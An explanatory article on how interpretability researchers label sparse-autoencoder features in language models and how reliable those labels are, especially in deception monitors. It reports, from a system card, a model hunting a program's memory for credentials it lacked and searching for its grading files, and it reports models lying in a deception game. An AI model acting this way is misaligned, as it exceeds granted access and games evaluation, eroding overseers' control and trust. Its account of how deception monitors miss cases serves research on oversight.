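# Confidence Grades for Feature Labels in Language Models: What the Evidence Shows and What Each Grade Permits

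## Features, labels and monitors

A feature label is a short description in ordinary words, such as "deception" or "Olympic athletes", that researchers attach to one recurring pattern in the internal activity of a language model. Usually a second language model proposes the label after reading some passages on which the pattern was strong. The practice belongs to interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how models work internally. People use labels to explore a model, to explain its behaviour and, more recently, to raise alarms about it. A label that is good enough for exploring a model may be far too unreliable for raising an alarm.

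### From activations to features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a long list of numbers. Each layer of the network changes the list a little. The list for a given token at a given layer is called an activation. The numbers result from training, and nobody assigns them a meaning.

Reading an activation one neuron at a time is the obvious approach, but it mostly doesn't work. A neuron is a single unit of the network that outputs a single number. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages that browsers send to web servers). Such a neuron is called "polysemantic", and knowing that it is active gives very little information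 about the text.

The usual explanation is superposition. If a model has to represent many more concepts than it has neurons, it can give each concept a direction, meaning a mixture of neurons, and let the directions overlap slightly. The overlap does little harm as long as only a few concepts are present at once, but every neuron then takes part in many mixtures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still classes this as a hypothesis. Bricken and colleagues themselves show that a neuron can become polysemantic without superposition. Their toy case has one on-off neuron and four kinds of input, A to D, each followed by a different token. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires only on A and about 0.7 if it fires on both A and B, so training favours the neuron that fires on both.

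Researchers have largely turned from studying neurons to studying directions, and their standard tool for finding directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a second, much simpler network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A feature here is a direction the SAE has learned, and the dictionary is the full set of features.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, write the SAE as two steps. The encoder computes how active each feature is:

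$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}_{i,\cdot} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\text{enc}}_i\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation, a list of $D$ numbers, and $i$ picks out one of the $F$ features in the dictionary. $\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}_{i,\cdot}$ is a list of $D$ learned weights for that feature; the dot means "multiply entry by entry and add up". The learned offset $b^{\text{enc}}_i$ shifts the result, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. What comes out, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$, is a single number, the feature's activation on this token, and for nearly all features it is zero. The decoder then rebuilds the original list:

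$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}$$

$\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}$ is the feature's direction, again $D$ numbers, $\mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}}$ is a constant list that the SAE adds every time, and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts the weights and offsets to make this quantity small, on average over many activations:

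$$\sum_{j=1}^{D} (x_j - \hat{x}_j)^2 \; + \; \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} \ell_i \, f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

The first sum runs over the $D$ numbers in the activation and penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises feature activity so that the SAE uses few features, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. The factor $\ell_i$ is the length of the feature's direction. Without it, the SAE could lower the penalty without changing its output by shrinking every feature's activity and lengthening its direction to compensate.

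Newer SAEs change the step that produces the zeros. A "TopK" SAE keeps only the $k$ largest feature activations on each token. A "JumpReLU" SAE learns a separate cut-off for each feature and sets activations below it to zero. So whether a feature counts as "active" on a token depends partly on the design of the SAE. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained JumpReLU SAEs for Google's open Gemma 3 models. They call the SAE's units "latents" to distinguish them from the concepts that a model supposedly represents. Most authors call both "features", but the direction of an SAE feature may not match any concept a person would recognise.

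*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* and *Towards Monosemanticity*, both from the autumn of 2023, brought SAEs into wide use on language models. In the second, Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer model with 512 neurons, concentrating on a dictionary of 4,096 features. It was unclear whether the method would work on a large model until Templeton and colleagues applied it, about eight months later, to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. Their three dictionaries had roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 on average were active on any one token. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, though the SAE was trained only on text.

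In the same experiment, about 65 per cent of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. That left about 12 million live features. The reconstructions captured at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. The rest, which could be as much as 35 per cent, has no features and therefore no labels.

Many dictionaries are now available for open models. Those in *Gemma Scope 2* have from about 16,000 to about a million features each. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers every layer of seven models from the Qwen family. The largest dense model in that set has 64 layers, with about 80,000 features per layer, which makes over five million features at a single sparsity setting. One person spending a minute on each feature, and working 2,000 hours a year, would need about 44 years to look at them all.

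Some researchers have become less enthusiastic about SAEs. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that the team has deprioritised fundamental research on SAEs but hopes others will find the release useful. Anthropic still uses SAE features in its safety work on current models.

### How a feature gets its label

People cannot label millions of features by hand, so language models do it. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical pipeline.

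They begin by running 10 million tokens of web text through the model and its SAE and recording where each feature is active. Some features drop out at this stage. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for the model Gemma 2 9B, 15 per cent never fired on the sample, and 30 per cent fired no more than 200 times. This was partly because the text was cut into short pieces of 256 tokens. With pieces of 1,024 tokens, only 5 per cent of features never fired.

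For each feature, the pipeline then picks 40 passages of 32 tokens on which the feature was active and gives them to an explainer model, with the active tokens highlighted and their strengths listed. The explainer writes a label for the feature. In one example, the passages included "will return to", "were forced to retreat" and "quickly circle back", and the explainer produced a label about prepositions and verbs of directional movement, often with a sense of return or reversal. Finally, another model, the scorer, receives the label and a mixture of passages and has to pick out the ones on which the feature is active. The label's automatic score is based on the scorer's success rate.

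The choice of passages strongly affects the label. Many labels are based on the top-activating examples, the passages where the feature is strongest. Paulo and colleagues found that such labels tend to be concise, specific, and accurate for those passages, but fail to cover the rest of the feature's activity. Sampling examples evenly across all activation levels can instead produce labels so broad that they mean little. A 32-token window is also too short to show anything that depends on longer context.

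Labeling features is cheap. Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing labels costs $200 per million features. An earlier estimate from EleutherAI, the open-source research group where most of them work, was $1,300 for 1.5 million features of the small model GPT-2, compared with roughly $200,000 by older methods. At these prices there is no reason to leave any feature unlabeled, and nobody has examined the vast majority of labels that now exist.

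Many of them end up on Neuronpedia, a public website that Johnny Lin created in 2023. It began as a reference for GPT-2's neurons, and for a while it was a game in which players wrote the explanations. They submitted over 10,000, and according to *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025), half of those scored higher than GPT-4's. By March 2025 the site held more than 50 million explanations, too many for players to help much.

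A feature's page on Neuronpedia typically shows its label, its top-activating examples, how often it fires, and the output words it makes more or less likely. The site's help page *SAE Features* explains that GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4 wrote the labels for many features after seeing their top activations. Visitors can vote on a label, propose another, or enter their own text to see whether the feature activates. Only some labels have a score. One of the site's newer explainers, *np_max-act-logits*, bases its label on the 24 tokens around the feature's strongest activation and the ten output words the feature promotes most.

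The evidence a visitor sees for a label can be thin. For example, Neuronpedia lists a feature with the label "documentation links and related topics", active on six in every 100,000 tokens. The feature raises the probability of "Introduction", "Concepts" and "Installation" as the next word, and lowers that of "documentation". This is roughly what one would expect just after a link to a software manual, so the label is plausible. But the page shows no example passages, only the words "No Known Activations" in their place.

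### What people do with labels

Wrong labels do little harm in browsing. Someone who searches for "sarcasm" and opens a mislabeled feature loses a minute. Researchers also use labels to form hypotheses. For example, someone who wonders why a model gave a strange answer can look at which features were active and design an experiment around one of them, but the experiment is wasted if that feature's label is wrong.

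A wrong label does more harm in a paper, because readers take it as a finding about the model. Templeton and colleagues reported features for deception, power-seeking and bias, but warned that a model that represents lying may only know about lies, which is different from being able to lie or actually lying. Readers who see only the label can easily miss this distinction.

In steering, an operator changes the model's computation while it produces text by setting a feature's activation to zero (ablation) or raising it (amplification). If the feature's label is wrong or incomplete, users can receive outputs that nobody intended.

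In an audit, investigators look through a model's behaviour for signs of danger, and feature labels influence what they notice. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) points out that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them "boring" ones to do with syntax or particular words. Nobody reads them all, so an important feature with a dull label is likely to be overlooked. Investigators also base conclusions on labels. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety document that accompanies the model, describes a session in which the model lacked the credentials for a task and searched for them in a running program's memory. A feature labelled "security risks and data leaks" fired as the search began. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model represented what it was doing as security-sensitive, an inference that depends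 on the label being accurate.

A labelling mistake does the most harm in a monitor, a rule that raises an alert when a chosen internal signal passes a threshold while the model is in use. The Mythos Preview card describes a similar method, which Anthropic ran on transcripts from the model's training. The team compared pairs of contrasting texts to find features for a prepared list of concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour and distress. They flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation in it fell in the top 1 per cent relative to a calibration set. Claude models grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded groups where the feature had activated for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about the concept or writing fiction. People then reviewed the most worrying groups. In one flagged transcript, the model searched the file system for the files that defined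 how its task would be graded while a "strategic manipulation" feature was active.

With that much filtering after it, a false alarm wastes some computing and perhaps a reviewer's time. A miss is worse because nobody has a reason to open a transcript that was never flagged.

### Counting alarms and misses

A few standard quantities describe such errors. As a hypothetical example, suppose careful readers have sorted 1,000 transcripts by whether they contain deception. A feature labeled "deception" counts as firing on a transcript when its highest activation there exceeds a chosen threshold.

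| | Feature fires | Feature does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception present | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Deception absent | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

- **Recall** is the share of true instances on which the feature fires: 80 of 100, or 80 per cent. The other 20 per cent is the miss rate.
- **The false-alarm rate** is the share of transcripts without deception on which the feature fires anyway: 45 of 900, or 5 per cent.
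- **Precision** is the share of firings that are true instances: 80 of 125, or 64 per cent.
- **The base rate** is how common the concept is in the material: 100 of 1,000, or 10 per cent.

Raising the threshold generally reduces false alarms but increases misses. Precision also depends on the base rate, and falls as the concept becomes rarer even if recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same. The threshold alone does not determine any of these figures. For example, a threshold set at the top 1 per cent of a calibration set will flag about one in a hundred similar transcripts whether the label is right or wrong.

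The label does not supply them either. Every passage that an explainer reads comes from the column where the feature fires, and top-activating examples come from the extreme end of that column. These passages can suggest that precision is high when the feature is strongly active, but they do not include the 20 deceptive transcripts on which it did not fire, which matter most for a monitor. Filling in the rest of the table takes other kinds of evidence, and the question is which kinds, and how much of each, can make a label guessed from forty passages reliable enough to use in a monitor.

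## What a feature label claims

How much evidence a label needs depends on how it is interpreted, and a single word like "deception" can be interpreted in several ways. Someone browsing a feature dictionary may read it as "this feature fires on passages about deceit". An engineer building a monitor may read it as "this feature fires when the model deceives, and seldom otherwise". An engineer trying to make the model more honest may read it as "turning this feature down will make the model lie less". Any one of these claims can be true while the other two are false.

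### Five claims in one word

People use a label to make at least five claims about a feature:

1. The feature fires on the concept, so its recall is high.
2. It fires on little else, so its false-alarm rate is low.
3. Both of these hold across a stated range of inputs, such as chat and computer code, or English and Chinese.
4. Raising or lowering the feature pushes the model's output in a matching direction.
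5. The model uses the feature to compute with the concept when it is running normally.

Each claim can fail separately. When one does, there is usually a rival label, meaning another description that fits everything observed so far. A feature labelled "deception" could fail like this:

| Claim | An observation that would refute it | A rival label that would survive |
|---|---|---|
| Fires on deception | The model lies to win a game and the feature stays silent | "fiction about liars" |
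| Fires on little else | The feature fires on a company's truthful statement that it did not pollute a river | "formal denial" |
| Does so across a stated range | The feature picks out lies that a prompt has ordered, but not lies the model tells unprompted | "instructions to deceive" |
| Pushes output to match | Amplifying the feature produces more tales of con artists and no more lies | "talk about deception" |
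| Model computes with it | With the feature at zero, the model tells the same lies in blunter words | "evasive wording" |

The first of these failures has more or less happened. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) adapted a party game in which one player secretly leads the opposing side. They gave each model an invented record of play, told it that it was the hidden leader, and had the other players demand to know which side it was on. All 38 models lied at least once. The researchers also looked at features from Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech". These features did not fire on most of the lies. The only expected feature that fired reliably was labelled "secrecy in interactions". DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings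 preliminary, and some models had as few as two trials. But even if the labels accurately describe what the features do on novels and news reports, a monitor built on them would have missed most of these lies.

Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of SAE features, part of a website on standards for interpretability claims, argues that it is circular to reject a deception label because the feature fails to fire on deceptive text, since the feature's activations defined the label. That seems right for the passages the explainer read. But it is wrong for lies that someone collects without looking at the feature, because nothing guarantees that the feature will fire on those.

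The best evidence on false alarms comes from a related tool, the probe, which is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations using labelled examples of one concept. In *Position*, a critique of research on human-like misbehaviour in AI, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) ran two published deception probes on honest material that resembles deceit, including sarcasm, a game of "wrong answers only", an actor rehearsing a deceptive line and a translator rendering someone else's lie. The probes often had high false-alarm rates. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes another confusion, between lying and negation, which is why the table includes "formal denial". The probes' error rates don't apply to SAE features, because probes learn from labelled examples and SAE features don't. The rival labels are still relevant, because a feature that responds to sarcasm or denial could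 just as easily get the label "deception".

Counting false alarms also requires a definition of deception. Gupta and colleagues count a false statement by a model playing a medieval peasant as honest, because the character doesn't know it is false. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) counts a false statement by a model playing a medieval physician as a lie, because the model gives the correct answer when it isn't playing a character. If a feature fired on both statements, it would be a false alarm under the first definition but a correct detection under the second.

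The experiments by von Klinski and colleagues also show that a detector can score well on one set of inputs and poorly on another. They asked models yes-or-no questions, such as whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged, prompting them to answer once as a helpful assistant and once as a character who believes falsehoods. One probe they tested reads the model's activations while it answers the follow-up question "Did you lie?". On Llama 3.3 70B, this probe had an AUROC of 0.90. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and anything lower means the detector tends to rank them in the wrong order. But every true answer had followed the assistant prompt and every false one a character prompt, so the probe might only have been distinguishing between the prompts. When both true and false answers followed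 the character prompt, its AUROC fell to 0.33.

Obedience to the prompt could also explain such results. A further test asked for answers in square brackets. For "What is 7+6?", the correct answer, "(13)", broke this rule, while the wrong answer, "[11]", followed it. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4, so they were ranking wrong answers that followed the rule above correct answers that broke it. The exception ranked answers backwards on several other tests. von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on examples in which truth and obedience conflict, and it passed. There may be other rival explanations that nobody has thought of. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on tests for three known rival explanations but had an AUROC of only 0.17 when the two kinds of answer shared a prompt.

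*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) adds the case in the table's third row. Probes that could tell honest instructions from deceptive ones did not consistently rank a model's actual lies. They could still tell the instructions apart on inserted responses that made no claim and so contained no lie.

Two studies of Llama 3.3 70B point in different directions on the fourth claim. DeLeeuw and colleagues had the model play a version of the party game about snails and slugs, and turned over 100 deception-related features down to their minimum and up to their maximum. The model went on lying about its side, though turning down a feature for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) gives an average truthfulness score on a benchmark of 0.44 when deception-related features were suppressed and 0.20 when they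 were amplified. Both studies included a feature labelled as tactical deception and misdirection methods. Claims about output seem to need a stated range just as much as claims about firing do.

Even when steering features clearly changes the output, their correct label can remain uncertain. In the second study, suppressing the features also made the model say it was conscious, and amplifying them made it deny this. The features may represent deception, in which case the denials are untrue, or they may represent role-play, which the labels of at least two of them mention. The paper argues against a third reading, general compliance with the model's safety training, on the ground that steering the features should then also have changed how readily the model produced disallowed content.

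Failed steering does not refute the first three claims either, and those are the only ones a monitor needs. Gupta and colleagues point out that the best direction for predicting a behaviour can differ from the best one for controlling it, and *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports such a split between detecting and controlling deception.

The fifth claim is the hardest to support. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal language in interpretability, describes a case from BERT, an older language model from Google. A probe could read parts of speech from BERT's activations with over 97 per cent accuracy. But when Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed various properties from the activations, the damage to BERT's word predictions did not correlate with how accurately a probe could read each property. A probe's accuracy therefore does not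 show how much the model uses a property. Strong amplification cannot show this either, because it can push a feature to five or ten times its usual strength, where the model may behave in ways it never does on its own.

### The 2023 test of neuron explanations

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) were early to separate claims about firing from claims about use. They studied single neurons, before SAEs became the standard tool. Earlier that year, Bills and colleagues had used GPT-4 to explain about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL and to score each explanation by the correlation between the neuron's real activations and those GPT-4 predicted from the explanation. About 1,700 neurons scored at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues tested a random 300 of these, so their sample came from the top 0.6 per cent of explanations.

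In what they call the observational mode, an explanation $E$ stands for a set of strings $S_E$. "Years between 2000 and 2003", for instance, covers "2000", "2001", "2002", "2003" and phrases such as "the year before 2002". The explanation is correct for neuron $a$ if, for every test string $q$,

$$a(q) > 0 \iff q \in S_E$$

In words, the neuron fires on every string in the set and on no others. To look for misses, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each explanation and write a sentence containing each one. A manual check found more than 95 per cent of these sentences valid. To look for false alarms, the researchers searched a large body of text for strings on which the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each one fitted the explanation.

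The neurons fired on 64 per cent of the strings that fitted their explanations (here called recall), and only 50 per cent of their firings were on strings that fitted (here called precision). The paper swaps the two terms because it treats the explanation as a prediction and the neuron's firing as the truth. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, was 0.56. A neuron explained as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday", failed to fire on "Thursday", and fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The precision figure depends on the mix of sentences in the test, so it would be different on ordinary text.

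GPT-4's own scores gave no warning. Among these 300 explanations, their correlation with F1 was −0.1. Huang and colleagues explain how this can happen with a neuron that fires only on "2000" and an explanation that reads "years 2000 and 2001". The score uses ten text samples, five from the neuron's strongest activations and five at random. If a fraction $r$ of samples contain "2001", the chance that the error shows up at all is

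$$1 - (1 - r)^5 \approx 5r$$

If "2001" appears in one sample out of a thousand, that is about half a percent. The explanation would almost always get a perfect score, even though it is wrong about half of what it covers.

The intervention mode tests whether the model uses the neuron to handle the concept. For example, while the model processes the prompt "The year after 2023 is", the experimenter replaces the neuron's value with the one it has for "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. The tasks covered concepts such as numbers, verbs and locations, which account for 27 per cent of all the explanations. No single neuron changed the model's behaviour on any task. Groups of neurons chosen by explanation score did about as badly as groups chosen at random, except on numerical expressions, where they did slightly better. Groups chosen by how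 closely their activations tracked the relevant words did far better than either. So some neurons mattered to these tasks, but the explanations were little help in finding them.

These figures are for neurons in an old model, so they can't be used as error rates for SAE features. The study's design and a complaint about wording do also apply to SAE features. A label can't be refuted until someone specifies what it covers, and more than 30 per cent of the explanations contained the phrase "related to". If a neuron with the explanation "mentions of pizza and related food items" fires on "lasagne", it is unclear whether that counts as a hit or a false alarm.

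### Two recent ways of sorting claims

Shi, Li and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim in their September 2026 review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. They use "feature" to mean a property, such as "is written in French", that the model's activations may carry.

1. Representation: some decoder with access to the activation estimates the property better than one without it.
2. Accessibility: a decoder of a stated kind recovers the property to within a stated error.
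3. Identification: a method recovers the property's direction itself, leaving only its sign, scale and place in the list undetermined.
4. Functional substitution: the model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces its activations.
5. Causal deployment: changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway.
6. Mechanistic faithfulness: the account correctly predicts the results of changes that it was not fitted to.

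For the second level they measure recovery by

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[(f - \hat{f})^2]}{\text{Var}[f]}$$

where $f$ is the true value of the property (say 1 for a deceptive text and 0 for an honest one), $\hat{f}$ is the decoder's estimate, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over inputs and $\text{Var}[f]$ is the variance of $f$. A perfect decoder gets 1, and one that always guesses the average gets 0.

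How well a concept can be read from a model depends heavily on the kind of decoder. Suppose a model stores two independent on-off properties in a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$, and each is present with probability $p$. One decoder reads a positive $h$ as the first property and a negative $h$ as the second. It is wrong only when both are present and cancel out, so its $R^2$ is $1 - p/(1-p)$, or about 0.99 when $p$ is 1 per cent. The best linear decoder gets 0.5 however rare the properties are. A concept can therefore be present even when a particular tool reads it badly. The silent features in the party game are evidence against their labels, but they don't show that the model had no internal sign of lying.

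Shi and colleagues do not assume that meeting one level implies meeting the one before it. A decoder may read a property well even if nobody has identified the property's direction, and a reconstruction may preserve a model's behaviour without reproducing how the model computes it.

Joshi and colleagues, writing in February 2026, use an older scheme, the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. For a "deception" feature, its three rungs correspond to three questions:

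- Association: does the feature fire more when the model lies?
- Intervention: does setting the feature to zero change how often the model lies?
- Counterfactual: would the model have told this particular lie, in this particular conversation, if the feature had been at zero?

Evidence from one rung is not enough to support a claim on the next. Automatic labels have evidence only from the bottom rung, because their scores measure only how well a description predicts when the feature fires on new text. Readers tend to take a label to mean that the feature corresponds to the concept it names, a claim that Joshi and colleagues place on the top rung.

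They also tried to measure how often papers overstate. Language models, with some human checking, compared the wording of 185 claims from 50 papers with the evidence behind them, and found that 53.5 per cent claimed more than their evidence supported. Their guide puts "This feature represents the concept of deception", for example, on the top rung. The 53.5 per cent figure is rough because the guide grades claims by their verbs, and some researchers write "represents" when they only mean that one can read the information off. Excluding claims counted as overstated only because of conventional phrases lowers the figure to 47 per cent.

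Their standard for the top rung may be too strict in requiring counterfactuals to have a full causal model of whatever stays fixed. A language model without random sampling is a deterministic program, so anyone can rerun the same conversation with one activation changed and see the new output. Counterfactuals about concepts are still difficult, because "if the model had not been deceiving" does not pick out any one change to the activations.

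The two schemes fit the five claims roughly as follows.

| Claim | Level in the superposition review | Rung of Pearl's ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Fires on the concept | Representation, accessibility | Association |
| Fires on little else | Representation, accessibility | Association |
| Does so across a stated range | None of its own | None of its own |
| Pushes output to match | Part of causal deployment | Intervention |
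| Model computes with it | Causal deployment, mechanistic faithfulness | Intervention, counterfactual |

Both schemes distinguish information that one can read from information that the model uses, as Huang and colleagues did, and neither treats the first as proof of the second. They are much coarser at the lowest level, which matters most for monitoring. A feature that misses 60 per cent of lies and one that misses 5 per cent can both be placed there. $R^2$ does measure degree, but it combines misses and false alarms into one number and describes only the mix of inputs used for the average.

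There is little in either about how to word the label. The six levels start from a property that someone has already named, whereas an SAE produces a direction that someone must name afterwards. Someone therefore has to choose between names such as "deception" and "formal denial" before the first level applies. Joshi and colleagues discuss this choice, but separately from the ladder. If a feature separates honest from dishonest texts in a test set, and the honest texts also happen to be more formal, the evidence supports "formality" and "honesty" equally. Only texts in which honesty and formality don't occur together can decide between the two labels. Joshi and colleagues conclude that a label belongs to a feature together with the set of texts used to test it.

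### What a grade attaches to

A grade, meaning a stated level of confidence, therefore has to apply to a label, a claim and a scope together. The scope is the model, layer, languages, text types and activation threshold for which someone has tested the label. The same feature could deserve a high grade for "fiction about liars" as a claim about when it fires on English novels, but no grade for "deception" as a claim about when it fires on a model's own chat replies. Good steering results would not raise either grade, because they are evidence about a different claim. If an engineer lowers the threshold to catch more cases, the old error figures no longer describe the feature in use, and the grade no longer applies until someone measures the errors again.

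## Automatic scores for labels

When a label has any evidence beyond the passages it came from, that evidence is usually an automatic score. Researchers use scores to throw out bad labels, choose between explainers and compare SAEs. All the methods compare a scorer's predictions, made from the label alone, with the feature's real activations on a set of passages. They differ in what the scorer predicts and how researchers choose the passages. The choice of passages can affect the score as much as the label does.

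### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

The oldest method, simulation, is the one that Bills and colleagues used to score their explanations of GPT-2's neurons, and researchers working on SAEs adopted it. The scorer reads the label and a passage, and predicts how active the feature is on each token, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and real activations, over the tokens of all the passages together:

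$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

Here $a_t$ is the real activation on token $t$, $\hat{a}_t$ is the predicted activation, and the bars mark averages. A perfect scorer gets 1, and a scorer whose predictions are unrelated to the feature gets about 0. Suppose the real activations on six tokens are 0, 0, 9, 0, 0 and 3, and the scorer predicts 0, 0, 10, 0, 0 and 0. It finds the larger peak but misses the smaller one, and $r$ is 0.94. Halving every prediction would leave $r$ the same, because $r$ depends on the pattern of the predictions and not their scale.

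Asking for a number on every token is expensive. Paulo and colleagues estimate that simulating 100,000 features on 100 passages each, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as scorer, costs about $18,700. A faster version makes all the predictions in one pass and costs $3,600, but it needs probabilities that most commercial model providers don't share. They proposed two cheaper tests, which cost about $600 to $700 for the same number of features.

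In detection, the scorer sees whole passages, some that activate the feature and some that don't, and answers yes or no to whether each fits the label. In fuzzing, each passage has some tokens marked, and the scorer judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. In activating passages, the marked tokens are those where the feature fired, and in the others they are tokens where it didn't.

The two tests catch different mistakes. A feature might fire on the word "the" only in legal contracts but have the label "the word 'the'". The label scores well on fuzzing, because the marked tokens are "the" in the correctly marked passages and other words in the incorrectly marked ones. It scores badly on detection, because nearly every English passage contains "the", so the scorer predicts that the feature fires on nearly all of them.

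A common way to turn yes-or-no answers into a score is balanced accuracy:

$$\text{BA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{activating passages accepted}}{\text{all activating passages}} + \frac{\text{silent passages rejected}}{\text{all silent passages}}\right)$$

A scorer that accepts everything gets 0.5, and so does one that guesses at random. Some researchers report the AUROC instead, which is also 0.5 for random guessing.

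Suppose a feature has the label "deception", and the scorer accepts 17 of 20 passages on which the feature fired. The other 20 passages are random web text on which it was silent, and the scorer accepts 3 of them. The score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{17}{20} + \frac{17}{20}\right) = 0.85$$

Now replace the random text with 20 passages about fraud, gossip and broken promises, on which the feature was also silent. The scorer accepts 11 of these, because "deception" seems to fit them, and so it rejects only 9:

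$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{17}{20} + \frac{9}{20}\right) = 0.65$$

The score has dropped by 0.20, although the feature, label, scorer and activating passages are the same as before. Random negatives test whether the label distinguishes the feature's passages from ordinary text, which a vague label can do, while closely related negatives test whether the label is narrow enough. A detection score therefore means very little without a description of the negatives, and Paulo and colleagues list the choice of non-activating examples as needing more work.

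The choice of activating passages also affects a label's score. Paulo and colleagues took ten passages from each tenth of the activation range and found that scorers did worse on weakly activating ones, particularly when the labels were written from the top-activating examples. Testing those labels only on the strongest passages would not have shown the drop.

Balanced accuracy does not measure the miss rate, which a monitor needs. If one passage in 1,000 contains deception, the chance that 20 random passages where the feature is inactive include a missed case is at most about 2 per cent. A feature that misses nine deceptions out of ten could therefore easily get a perfect score.

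### The four measures in FADE

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, replace the single score with four, which they call clarity, responsiveness, purity and faithfulness.

For clarity, an evaluator model writes new passages that fit the label, and the researchers check whether these activate the feature more strongly than random natural text does. They compare every written passage with every random one:

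$$G = \left|\,2 \cdot \frac{\text{number of pairs with } a_c > a_n}{\text{number of pairs}} - 1\,\right|$$

In each pair, $a_c$ is the feature's activation on a passage that fits the label, and $a_n$ is its activation on one that doesn't. $G$ is a rescaled AUROC that equals 1 if the fitting passage has the higher activation in every pair and 0 if it does in half of them. $G$ uses an absolute value because a neuron can signal a concept by activating less, so $G$ is also 1 if the fitting passage has the lower activation in every pair.

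Responsiveness applies the same formula to natural passages sampled from different activation levels. The evaluator rates each passage 0 if the concept is absent, 1 if partly present and 2 if clearly present. The score leaves out passages rated 1.

Purity uses the same ratings to ask whether anything else activates the feature strongly. It is the average precision:

$$AP = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\, p_j$$

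It is computed from the passages sorted by activation, strongest first. Among the first $j$ passages, $p_j$ is the share that fit the label, and $r_j$ is the share of all fitting passages found so far. The sum therefore averages the precision at each point where a fitting passage appears.

Adding text without the concept can lower purity while leaving responsiveness unchanged. In an invented example, three passages that fit the label have activations of 9, 7 and 2, and three that don't fit have activations of 8, 1 and 0. The fitting passage has the higher activation in seven of the nine possible pairs, so responsiveness is 2 × 7/9 − 1, or 0.56. When all six passages are sorted by activation, the fitting ones are first, third and fourth, so purity is the average of 1/1, 2/3 and 3/4, or 0.81. If there are instead ten non-fitting passages at each of 8, 1 and 0, responsiveness is still 0.56,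 but purity drops to 0.47. Like precision, purity depends on the base rate, so purity scores from two different mixes of text are not comparable.

Faithfulness concerns the model's output. The researchers multiply the feature's activation by several factors while the model writes, and the evaluator judges how many of the continuations express the concept:

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{\max(\max(\mathbf{R}) - R_0,\; 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

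$\mathbf{R}$ lists the share of continuations that contain the concept at each factor, and $R_0$ is that share when the feature is at zero. If 5 per cent of continuations mention belts with the feature at zero and 43 per cent do at the most effective factor, faithfulness is 0.38/0.95, or 0.40.

The pattern across the measures can show what is wrong with a label. One feature in the study responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but is labeled "belt". Natural passages that activate it strongly contain the word, so responsiveness and purity are high. Clarity is low because an evaluator asked for passages about belts rarely produces the idiom. Another feature responds to "each" and also to many unrelated common words, which lowers clarity and purity. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), a paper on writing labels in a structured language instead of free prose, adopted the same four measures.

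Puri and colleagues also compared their measures with simulation scores. They used labels for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B from an explainer trained on labels with high simulation scores. Among about 1,000 randomly chosen neurons, the 10% with the highest simulation scores were only slightly above average on clarity and responsiveness, and below average on purity.

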